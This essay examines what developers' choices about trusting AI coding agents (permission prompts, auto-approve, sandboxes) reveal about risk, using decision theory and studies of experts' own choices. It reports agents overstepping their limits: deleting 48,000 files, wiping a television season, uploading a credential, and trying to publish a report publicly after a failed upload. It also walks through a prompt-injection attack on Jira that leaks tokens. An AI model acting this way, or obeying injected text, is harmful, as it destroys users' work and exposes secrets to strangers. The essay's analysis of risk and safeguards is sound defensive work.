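# What experts' own willingness to trust AI agents reveals about the risk

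## AI agents and the choices people make about trusting them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending email, toward a goal that a person gave it. Software developers, who work with agents more than most people, face the question of trust in routine work. Partway through a task, the agent stops and asks whether it may run a command on the developer's computer. The developer can read the command and work out what it would do, or approve it unread because the last forty were harmless. The request may also never appear, because she switched such requests off last month or the software came with them off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a moment like this as typical of work with coding agents. In an April 2026 survey, 59% of developers said they used coding agents.

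The request is a permission prompt. A setting that lets the agent act without asking each time is auto-approve.

How much harm an agent can do depends on what it can access. A plain chatbot only exchanges text, but an agent works in a loop: the model picks an action, software on the computer carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Unless it is confined, the agent has the same access as the developer running it. It can read or delete files outside the project, including ones that hold passwords. It can also install software, change code that colleagues share, and use any cloud account the developer has logged in to. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams, points out that partial bans are hard to enforce. An agent barred from opening a certain file but allowed to run any command can write a script that opens it.

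### The ladder of choices

People who use, secure or build agents in their work (practitioners, from here on) can settle on any of several levels of trust.

| Choice | What it costs | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Use no agent | All the work an agent would have done | Everything the person's own agent could touch, but not data that a colleague's agent handles |
| Read-only use | The person makes every change by hand | Files and services against changes, but not secrets that the agent can read and pass on |
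| Approve each action | An interruption at most edits, commands and network requests | Whatever the person would catch on reading |
| Auto-approve some actions | Time to set rules and to review afterwards | Whatever falls outside the rules |
| Auto-approve, with a second model as reviewer | Occasional false alarms | Whatever the second model recognises as dangerous |
| Auto-approve everything | Almost nothing, until something goes wrong | Next to nothing |

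Permission levels are less distinct in practice than in a table. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a read-only setting in which it must ask before it edits a file, runs a command or uses the network. The nearest setting in Anthropic's Claude Code is "plan mode", which blocks edits in most sessions but still lets the agent run commands to explore the project.

Approving each action is a careful choice if the person reads each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this can mean dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. People under that load stop paying close attention, which the industry calls approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, the importance of the task and trust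 in the agent. The same approval setting therefore protects a developer better at some times than at others.

Developers who auto-approve only some of an agent's actions may keep much less control than they think. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent change files in the project folder and run a few file commands there, including deletion, while the developer reviews the changes later. Developers can also write rules that approve particular commands in advance. A rule that covers one test suite gives the agent little extra freedom, but a rule that covers every Python script removes nearly all of the developer's control, since a Python script can do almost anything the developer can.

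A second model can review an agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks riskier actions before they run and blocks those such as mass deletion or sending sensitive data to outsiders. Anthropic tells users that the mode "does not guarantee safety". *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article from March 2026, grants that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. It is an improvement for someone who had turned all checks off.

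Users can also turn off nearly all of an agent's permission checks. Anthropic named its command for this "dangerously skip permissions" and warns that it gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. Only a few checks remain, such as those on commands that would wipe the user's home directory. OpenAI's equivalent, which also removes the agent's sandbox, has the alias "yolo".

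On every rung that involves an agent, the agent can run inside or outside a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files, networks and accounts it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. By default, Codex on a developer's own machine can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. A sandbox takes work to maintain because each new thing the agent needs means more configuration, and many tasks need the network.

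A sandbox also offers only limited protection. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and connections to external services run outside it. An agent can still leak anything inside the sandbox. For example, it can leak a password file in the project folder if it has access to untrusted websites.

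Approval settings alone may not show how much a developer trusts an agent. Suppose two developers have both turned off every approval prompt. One runs the agent in a sealed container with a copy of the code and no network access, while the other runs it on a laptop logged in to the company's cloud. Their approval settings would be identical, yet the first developer may trust the agent less than a colleague who clicks "approve" all day on an unrestricted machine.

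### Four kinds of failure

The most common complaint about agents is work that is wrong but visible, which is probably the least dangerous kind of failure. For example, a developer asks for one bug fix and the agent also rewrites three other files. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, took an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. The evidence of these failures is in the changed code, where the developer can inspect it, although a subtle error in unfamiliar code can still pass review.

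People tend to notice an agent's destructive actions within minutes or days, though by then the damage may be permanent. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment. The folder contained junctions, pointers to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of television.

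Leaks are harder to notice than failures that visibly break something. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. If that upload had gone through, the engineer might have seen nothing wrong, because the original file would still have been in place and the task would have been finished. The owner of a leaked credential may not find out until a stranger uses it, if at all.

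Prompt injection is the fourth kind, and it is a cause of harm more than a type of harm. The term means instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which it may follow as if its user had given them. The weakness comes from how language models work. The user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the web page it has just opened all end up in one long text, and the model has no rigorous way to tell which parts are orders and which are merely content. *Agentic AI and Security* retells an attack of this sort on Jira, a program for tracking work tickets:

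1. A company's Jira fills automatically with support requests from the public.
2. An attacker submits a request that asks for any long strings beginning with certain characters, the characters with which a common type of login token begins.
3. An employee has an agent look through the tickets.
4. The agent reads the request, finds matching tokens and posts them as a comment that the public can see.

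The attack requires sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. The employee in the example sees only an agent reading tickets, and a competent attacker will want the attack to stay hidden.

So practitioners learn a lot from daily experience about agents' faulty work, something about their destructive actions, and much less about data leaks and prompt injection. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied based their understanding of agents mainly on what they could observe and review, and were less sure how agents used data or what else happened out of view. Developers who review an agent's code carefully also do not always review its actions as closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who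 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### Three groups of experts

"Experts trust these tools" can refer to quite different people.

Frequent users know from hundreds of sessions how an agent behaves on their own projects, but they mostly know about the failures they can see.

Security specialists, who study how systems fail under deliberate attack, have tended to be more pessimistic. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He wrote that in 2025 or earlier, and vendors (the companies that sell agents or the models behind them) have since reported much better defences. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but he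 wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He also doesn't see how it could catch an attack in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second tool, and that tool carries out the theft.

Willison responded to his doubts by restricting agents rather than giving them up. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototype tools he released in November 2026 that force every command from a coding agent to run in a sandbox, with access only to the folders and network hosts its user allows. A survey that measured only whether people use AI agents would count him alongside people who have never thought about the problem.

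The third group, the people who build agents, sees incident logs and test results that outsiders do not. Anthropic staff told Willison at a public event in July 2026 that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) adds that developers there now routinely give the company's model enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier. OpenAI also lets a reviewing model handle approvals for its own use of Codex, but it requires the sandbox and does not allow open-ended network access. These choices deserve attention because the people making them are well informed, but their companies have a product to sell, and most customers do not have an AI laboratory's engineers on hand when something breaks.

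The groups overlap, since someone who builds a coding agent probably uses it all day. Still, most surveys and usage records describe the first group, the users. Wu and colleagues admitted only current users of coding agents to their survey of 203 developers, and Salerno and colleagues required experience with agents. Telemetry, which software records automatically as people use it, covers only users. A developer who tried an agent, found a password in the wrong place and stopped using agents would be missing from Wu and colleagues' survey and from any current usage record.

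### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what people say they want, fear or would do, from revealed preference, which is what their choices imply about what they want and believe. If a developer tells a survey that she worries about leaked credentials but starts every session with the agent's permission prompts turned off, her stated and revealed preferences differ. People usually believe the behaviour, because a survey answer commits her to nothing, while she has to live with the results of what she does.

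An AI agent's settings do not always reflect a user's choice. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and later on every plan. Users who had already picked another default could keep it, though many of them got a one-time question asking whether they wanted to switch. Many people now in auto mode therefore never chose it. Their settings reflect Anthropic's judgement of the risk, so citing them as independent support for that judgement counts it twice. Users' responses to permission prompts can be misleading too. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the hundredth "yes" may come from fatigue.

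A vendor can draw on records from millions of sessions, while a practitioner sees only a few hundred, but the vendor earns money when people trust its product and decides which results to publish. The practitioner usually has no such stake, and may lose files, money or a job if the trust is misplaced. For a practitioner's choice to carry information about risk that a vendor's claim does not, the practitioner must at least have made the choice and been in a position to notice if it was going badly.

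## What a choice can reveal about risk

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed explaining what consumers buy without referring to what goes on in their minds. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure, or "utility", that goods gave people, which nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference by choice (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she has revealed that she prefers apples. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent.

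Most economists only partly accepted Samuelson's view. They still tend to think of a preference as something in a person's mind that helps explain what she does, and Samuelson himself may have come to agree. His term for the idea, "revealed preference", is still in use.

Amartya Sen criticized the idea that choices reveal preferences in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who live by a code of loyalty will stay silent. An observer who sees only their silence would conclude that each likes that outcome best, when each might prefer to confess and serve less time. People's choices can reflect codes or habits rather than what they want.

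Choices also depend on beliefs. Two investors may want money equally, but one buys a share because she thinks the price will rise, while the other sells it because he thinks the price will fall. Given suitable beliefs, almost any choice fits almost any set of wants. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

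A shopper's choice of an apple is fairly easy to interpret, since she knows what an apple is. It is much harder to infer what a developer believes about the danger when she turns off an AI agent's permission prompts, because her choice also depends on what she wants, what she stands to lose and what she is used to. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that one could measure a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept, where the stakes are stated in advance. The developer is also betting, but an outsider does not know her stakes, and she may not know them herself.

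### The bet behind a skipped safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs a person c each time she uses it, mostly in time and interruption. With probability p it prevents a harm that would cost her L. If she always uses it, she pays c each time. If she never does, she loses p × L on average. She is better off without the safeguard when

c > p × L, which is the same as p < c/L.

A person who skips the safeguard acts as if p is below c/L. She could be wrong about p, and c/L could be quite high.

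In an invented example, reading an agent's requests properly takes $2 worth of a developer's attention per session. This would prevent a harm that happens once in 2,000 sessions and would cost her $3,000 in lost work. Her expected loss from not reading is $1.50 a session, so she saves 50 cents by skipping. She would be right to skip whenever the chance of that harm was below 1 in 1,500 per session.

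An outsider who sees only the setting on her screen knows none of these numbers. The developers in this table (also invented) might all have turned their prompts off:

| Situation | Cost of safeguard (c) | Own loss (L) | Skipping pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project, ordinary day | $2 | $3,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Same project, just before a deadline | $20 | $3,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Disposable container with a copy of the code | $2 | $100 | 1 in 50 |
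| Freelancer logged in to a client's live database | $2 | $60,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

If the freelancer has thought it through, her choice implies a lot of confidence in the agent. The developer with the container could expect the agent to cause trouble every few weeks and still skip the prompts.

The probability p covers only harms that the safeguard would have prevented. If an agent does something harmful in one session out of 100, and a tired developer reading her prompts would catch one such action in 20, then p is again 1 in 2,000, and she again skips the prompts. She may think the agent is dangerous but the prompts are useless. Approval fatigue makes this realistic, so turning off prompts is weaker evidence of trust in the agent than it seems.

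The rule also assumes that people care only about averages. Many would pay more than $1.50 to avoid a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $3,000, for the same reason they buy insurance. If a person like that skips the safeguard, she must think p is lower still.

### Losses that fall on other people

So far L has been the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the person who chose. Agents can also cause external loss, which falls on others, such as customers whose records leak. If the example also includes $50,000 of external loss, the developer's own expected loss is still $1.50 a session, but the expected loss to everyone, including her, is $26.50. Skipping the safeguard still saves her a net 50 cents a session, but it costs everyone together a net $24.50. Skipping it would benefit everyone together only if p were below 1 in 26,500.

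This can happen even if she is careful and knows p exactly. Her customers would still be wrong to take an expert's working without prompts as proof that the risk to them is small. Her choice is a judgement about her own $3,000. It bears on their $50,000 only to the extent that she cares about them, or that a court or an employer would make her pay.

### What a refusal shows

The same reasoning applies to people who won't use an agent at all. Let b be what the agent would save a developer per session, and suppose that no safeguard removes the remaining risk. Refusing is better for her when b < p × L, so if she refuses, she is acting as if p is greater than b/L.

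If an agent would save an expert $40 a session but could cost her $3,000, refusing to use it implies that she puts the risk of that loss above 1 in 75, which would be alarming from someone well informed. If it would save her only $1, because she works in an obscure programming language that the agent handles badly, refusing implies only that she puts the risk above 1 in 3,000. If it would save her nothing, her refusal isn't evidence of danger. People also refuse because they enjoy writing code or worry about losing the skill.

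The choice also depends on whether a person counts external losses. Two developers may agree that p is 1 in 1,000 and that the agent saves $40 a session. One counts only the $3,000 she would lose herself, puts the expected loss at $3 and uses the agent. The other also counts the $50,000 that strangers would lose, gets an expected loss of $53 and refuses. They disagree about whose losses count, but an outsider could easily think they disagree about how safe the agent is.

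### Clean records and rare harm

A developer judges p largely from her own experience, and if the harm is rare, she has usually not seen it. A developer who runs three sessions every working day completes about 750 a year. If harm occurs in 1 in 2,000 sessions, the chance that she sees none in that year is (1 − 1/2,000)^750, or about 69%.

Of 1,000 developers like her, about 687 have no bad sessions in a year, 258 have one and 55 have more than one. Most of them can honestly say that nothing has ever gone wrong, but together they should expect about 375 harmful events. On the figures above, skipping the safeguard saves the group $1.5 million worth of attention and costs it about $1.1 million in lost work, so the developers come out ahead as a group, while other people lose almost $19 million.

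A record of n sessions without an event rules out, with 95% confidence, only event rates above roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

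After 750 clean sessions, the upper limit on p is 1 in 250. At that rate the developer's expected loss would be $12 a session, six times what the safeguard costs her. To show from her own record that p is below 1 in 1,500, where skipping the safeguard starts to save money, she would need 4,500 clean sessions, or six years of work. The agent would change long before then, because vendors replace the model several times a year. And with prompt injection, an attacker chooses when the first failure happens.

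The figure of 1 in 250 is the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, so it should not be treated as an estimate of the risk. Someone who planned around it would take many unnecessary precautions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this criticism of the rule from a Bayesian point of view. A Bayesian starts with beliefs about the rate, called a prior, and updates them with the data. The paper warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count of events is zero.

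The developer's decision depends on which prior she uses. One common "ignorant" prior treats every possible rate as equally likely, and after 750 clean sessions it gives an average estimate of 1 in 752. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and near one, and gives 1 in 1,502. With the first estimate, her expected loss is $3.99 a session, and she should keep the safeguard. With the second, it is a fraction of a cent under $2, and she should drop it. Her own record isn't enough to decide, so she needs information from elsewhere, as the paper recommends. If a colleague with a similar set-up has had one such harm in 2,000 sessions, pooling the two records gives 1 in 2,750, and she can drop the safeguard with a little more confidence.

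### Learning about risk by running into it

Psychologists have studied how people choose when they know about a rare outcome only from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw only two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click drew one outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click for free as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Each student faced three of the six problems, and each point was worth two cents.

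One of the problems closely resembles a decision about a safeguard. Students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give less weight to rare outcomes, although in one problem it was not statistically significant.

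The students who clicked made few draws, with a median of 15 across the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would predict. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected went on to gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Later draws also seemed to matter more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

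Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error, more than psychology, explains why people who learn the odds from experience seem to underweight rare events. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble that pays out 2.5% of the time, about 82 of them will never see it pay. As far as those 82 know, the payout doesn't exist, so they aren't underweighting it. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data, replacing the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose when they are told the odds, which says they give rare events *too much* weight. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds afterwards. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation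 of 0.97.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error did not fully explain the effect. *Sample decisions with description and experience* cites some experiments that found the gap, some that found none and some that found the reverse. The largest body of evidence is in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), where Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, far below the original 36. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, as someone deciding on a safeguard does, and in those choices it grew as the rare event became rarer. Small samples were the largest cause, but some gap remained in studies that had almost eliminated sampling error.

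In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tested four possible causes of the gap in a single experiment. Only the shortage of rare events in people's samples produced a significant gap by itself. Participants whose samples reflected the true odds generally gave rare events too much weight, as people do when they read the odds.

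Fox and Hadar seem to have been right about most of it. The cause makes little difference to an outsider watching developers, because someone who has never encountered a harm will tend to act as if it were rarer than it is. The cause matters more for the remedy, since showing developers other people's incident records should help a good deal if the problem is mainly small samples.

None of these experiments involved AI agents, and the stakes were small sums of money. Their rare events were also far more common than 1 in 2,000, but frequency matters less than the number of events a person should expect to have seen. That number is 0.2 for eight draws at 2.5% and about 0.4 for 750 sessions at 1 in 2,000. After a year of daily work, the developer therefore knows about as much about the rare harm as a student knows about the rare event after eight clicks. Her experience does make her a good judge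 of the agent's everyday mistakes, because they give her the quick, regular feedback that expert intuition needs to become reliable.

### How much one choice is worth

A choice can be evidence about risk without proving anything. The usual measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the choice if the agent were safe divided by its probability if the agent were risky. Multiplying the earlier odds that the agent is safe by this ratio gives the updated odds.

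Suppose an agent causes harm in either one session out of 20,000 ("safe") or one out of 500 ("risky"), and an outsider thinks the two are equally likely. With the earlier stakes, the developer's expected private loss per session is 15 cents if the agent is safe and $6 if it is risky, so a developer who knew the truth would skip a $2 safeguard only if the agent were safe. Real developers know less and have different stakes, so suppose instead that 90% of well-informed developers would skip the safeguard if the agent were safe, and 30% would if it were risky. A developer is then three times as likely to skip it if the agent is safe, so an outsider who sees one do so should move from 50% to 75% confidence that the agent is safe. An outsider who began at 10% should move to 25%.

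Now suppose that the developers can hardly tell safe agents from risky ones, and that 80% would skip the safeguard with a safe agent and 75% with a risky one. The ratio is 1.07, so seeing a developer skip the safeguard raises the outsider's estimate that the agent is safe from 50% to only about 52%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the rate of skipping would change if the danger were different, not on how high the rate is.

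The unusual choice can be more informative than the common one. In the well-informed group, 10% would keep the safeguard if the agent were safe and 70% if it were risky. Since a member of this group is seven times as likely to keep it if the agent is risky, seeing one do so should lower the outsider's confidence that the agent is safe from 50% to about 13%. This holds only if people keep safeguards because of danger. If company policy requires a safeguard, keeping it is not evidence either way.

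The same method can measure how strong a developer's clean record is as evidence. The chance of a year of 750 sessions without harm is 96% with the safe agent and 22% with the risky one, a ratio of 4.3. That is decent evidence, stronger than a well-informed stranger's choice, but it assumes that she notices every harm. If she would notice only one in ten, which may be generous for leaked credentials, the ratio drops to about 1.2. Her record is then nearly worthless as evidence about leaks, even after a year of use.

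### Why actions can say more than claims

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check or enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, but becomes less so as their interests diverge. A colleague who says an agent is safe enough for your shared project has little reason to mislead you. A vendor wants to sell the agent whether or not it is safe, so a bare assurance from the vendor has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

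Actions can be better evidence because they can be costly, but cost alone isn't enough. Michael Spence showed in a 1973 paper on job markets that the action must also cost more for people who lack the quality it is meant to signal. In his model, employers can infer something about a worker's ability from her degree, even if she learned nothing useful, provided that getting one is harder for less able people. An expensive advertising campaign costs a vendor the same whether its agent is safe or risky, so the expense alone is weak evidence of safety. Working without a safeguard is stronger evidence, because it costs a developer 15 cents a session if the agent is safe and $6 if it is risky.

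Vendors can make their claims costly in the same way. If a vendor promised to refund the $3,000 whenever its agent did the damage, a million sessions would cost it about $150,000 with the safe agent and $6 million with the risky one. A vendor that knew its agent was risky would hesitate to make that promise. Contracts, audits and legal penalties for false statements also make false claims more expensive, though usually by less.

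The developer's advantage over the vendor depends on her knowing, at least roughly, which kind of agent she has. If she doesn't, she pays the $6 without having expected to, so it doesn't affect her decision, and her choice is as uninformative as cheap talk.

### Many people, few witnesses

One developer's choice is weak evidence, but the choices of thousands add up to strong evidence if they decide independently. Two papers from 1992 explain what happens when people copy one another.

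In Abhijit Banerjee's "A Simple Model of Herd Behavior", 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially leans very slightly towards restaurant A, and each person has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but can infer that the first had one for A. The two tips cancel out, so she follows her initial leaning and goes to A as well. Because she would have gone there whatever her tip was, the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up in A, although 99 of their tips favoured B.

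Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an informational cascade. A simplified version of their model shows how little evidence a crowd's agreement can provide. Developers decide one after another whether to drop a safeguard. Each has a private impression of whether that is safe, which is right 70% of the time, and each sees what the earlier developers did. A developer follows her own impression if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the first two drop the safeguard, and the third has the impression that this is unsafe. Her one impression is outweighed by their two, so she drops it too, and so does everyone after her.

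Each independent impression has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, so the first two choices together give a ratio of about 5.4. The third developer would have made the same choice whatever her own impression, so her choice adds no evidence, and neither do later ones. An outsider who sees 1,000 developers working without the safeguard therefore has only as much evidence as the first two choices provide. If ten developers had decided separately and all agreed, the ratio would be about 4,800. Herds in this model settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, regardless of size.

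Each person in the model acts sensibly on what she knows, yet the group still wastes almost all of its information. Bikhchandani and his co-authors also pointed out that cascades are fragile. Because everyone in the line is relying on a couple of early impressions, a modest piece of public news can reverse their choices. If thousands of developers restored their permission prompts in the week after a well-publicised accident, that would not mean that they had each found something wrong.

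Real developers are less isolated than the people in these models. They can share reasons and incident reports as well as see one another's choices, which helps to prevent cascades. But they also copy one another's configuration files, follow the same tutorials and accept the same defaults. Ten developers who each tested an agent before their colleagues had settled on a habit would provide better evidence of the agent's risk than all the people who later adopted that habit.

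## Whether experts' own choices track risk and quality in other fields

Nobody has measured how differently well-informed developers treat safe and risky AI agents, so the likelihood ratios above are invented. Researchers in other fields have measured something close to these ratios by comparing experts' choices with those of similar people who know less.

### Pharmacists and headache pills

In 2013, a bottle of 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29 at the American pharmacy chain CVS, while the chain's own aspirin, with the same dose and active ingredient, cost $1.99. Either Bayer's tablets are better in some way that the label doesn't show, or many of the people who buy them are making a mistake. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tried to find out which by studying the purchases of people who should know.

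Researchers used records from American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed the same households about their jobs and knowledge. Their main comparison covered 279,499 purchases of headache remedies by 39,555 households. Store brands made up 74% of the pills bought overall, but 91% where the main shopper was a pharmacist. After adjusting for income and other characteristics, and comparing people who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the store brand, and nurses and other health workers were 8 points more likely.

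Knowledge seems to explain most of the gap. Among shoppers who correctly named the active ingredients of five well-known brands and firmly agreed that store brands were just as safe, the gap between pharmacists or doctors and everyone else shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance. Staff discounts are an unlikely explanation, since pharmacists and doctors who were out of work also favoured store brands.

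The expertise was also narrow. Health workers were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda. Chefs were 12 percentage points more likely to buy them, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef cut the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Chefs evidently think many food brands are worth paying for.

The main weakness is the assumption that experts and other people would benefit equally from a brand. If believing in Bayer makes a headache fade faster, the believer gets a benefit from the brand that a pharmacist can't. A pharmacist's choice is also good evidence that the cheap pill works, but weaker evidence about rare contamination. She knows that two pills have the same active ingredient, but she probably knows little more than her customers about faults in a particular factory. In 2006, for example, one manufacturer's store-brand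 acetaminophen was recalled because some pills could contain metal fragments.

### Estate agents selling their own homes

Estate agents have a reason not to share everything they know with clients. Suppose an agent personally keeps 1.5% of the sale price. If she holds out for an extra $11,100 on a client's $300,000 house, she earns about $167 for the additional work and delay, but she would keep the whole $11,100 if the house were her own.

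In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) examined nearly 100,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including a few thousand in which real-estate agents sold their own homes. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Agents seemed to advise clients to accept offers they would have rejected for their own homes.

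A rival explanation is that agents own nicer houses. Levitt and Syverson adjusted for the features they could observe, but a database that lists the number of bedrooms may not mention a new kitchen. In a 2018 working paper, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith found a similar premium of 3 to 4% in Phoenix and Atlanta, but it disappeared once they controlled for the wording of the property listings. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (2020), concludes that earlier estimates had left out relevant features of the houses.

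That challenge is serious but perhaps not decisive, because agents write the listings. If they describe their own homes more persuasively, adjusting for the wording could remove part of the effect Levitt and Syverson wanted to measure. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* reports a smaller premium of about 1.6%, or $3,200, for sellers with an estate agent's licence. Sellers whose spouse, sibling or parent had a licence got about the same, which suggests that useful knowledge passes through families. It also suggests that agents and their relatives gain partly by timing the market.

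The size of the premium is therefore uncertain and could be zero. Anyone comparing how experts and novices use AI agents could make the same kind of error by recording who turned off permission prompts but not who used a sandbox.

### Doctors as patients

Doctors' choices about their own care may be a weaker guide to quality than one would expect, given that they know far more about medicine than most patients and have their own health at stake. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, compared doctors who received care through the US Military Health System with similar patients who weren't doctors. They checked whether each group received care that guidelines recommend and avoided care that guidelines consider wasteful. The doctors did only slightly better, and not on every measure.

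Doctors, like everyone else, can know what they should do and not get round to it, so it would be odd to conclude that the guidelines don't matter. They may also disagree with a guideline, or go along with whatever their own doctor suggests. This last possibility is the study's main weakness as evidence about choice, because a medical record shows what care someone received but not who decided on it.

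When doctors do behave differently from other patients, the reason can be hard to identify. *Are doctors using more preventive medication for cardiovascular disease?*, a Swedish study, examined statins and blood-pressure drugs taken to prevent heart disease. It considers whether doctors judge their own risk differently, but also notes that they may be diagnosed more often, that they trust medical treatment more, and that they can write their own prescriptions in Sweden. Some doctors may therefore take statins simply because they can get them more easily.

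Doctors' choices for themselves can also differ from their advice. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, gave American primary care physicians one of two imaginary cases. They randomly assigned each physician either to imagine being the patient and choose a treatment, or to recommend a treatment to a patient.

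In the first case, a patient with colon cancer had to choose between two operations that each cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first operation, the remaining 20% died within two years. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, quotes the researchers' view that the best choice depends on how a patient weighs the complications against the risk of death. Among the 242 physicians who took part, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the operation with more deaths, compared with 24.5% of those advising a patient. In the second case, 698 physicians considered treatment for a new strain of bird flu, and the corresponding figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

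The illnesses were imaginary, and more than half of the physicians did not reply. *When the doctor is a patient* (Khan, 2011) gives a response rate of 48.4% for the cancer case and says that 1,600 physicians were approached for the flu case, which makes that rate about 44%. But random assignment meant that the two groups knew the same things on average, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gaps of 13 and 14 points between them. Those gaps are nearly as large as the 15 points that separated pharmacists and doctors from other shoppers. The physicians apparently gave complications more weight when they imagined suffering them.

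*Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* found a similar but smaller gap. Surgeons recommended surgery to patients 44.2% of the time and chose it for themselves 38.5% of the time.

People often ask a doctor what she would do in their place because they expect her answer to be more honest than her advice. It may be, but it also reflects her own preferences, such as how much she would mind living with a colostomy. A patient who would accept almost any complication to stay alive should prefer the advice. Similarly, a developer who hates interruptions may run an agent unsupervised and tell a colleague not to, without being dishonest in either case.

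### Security specialists and ordinary users

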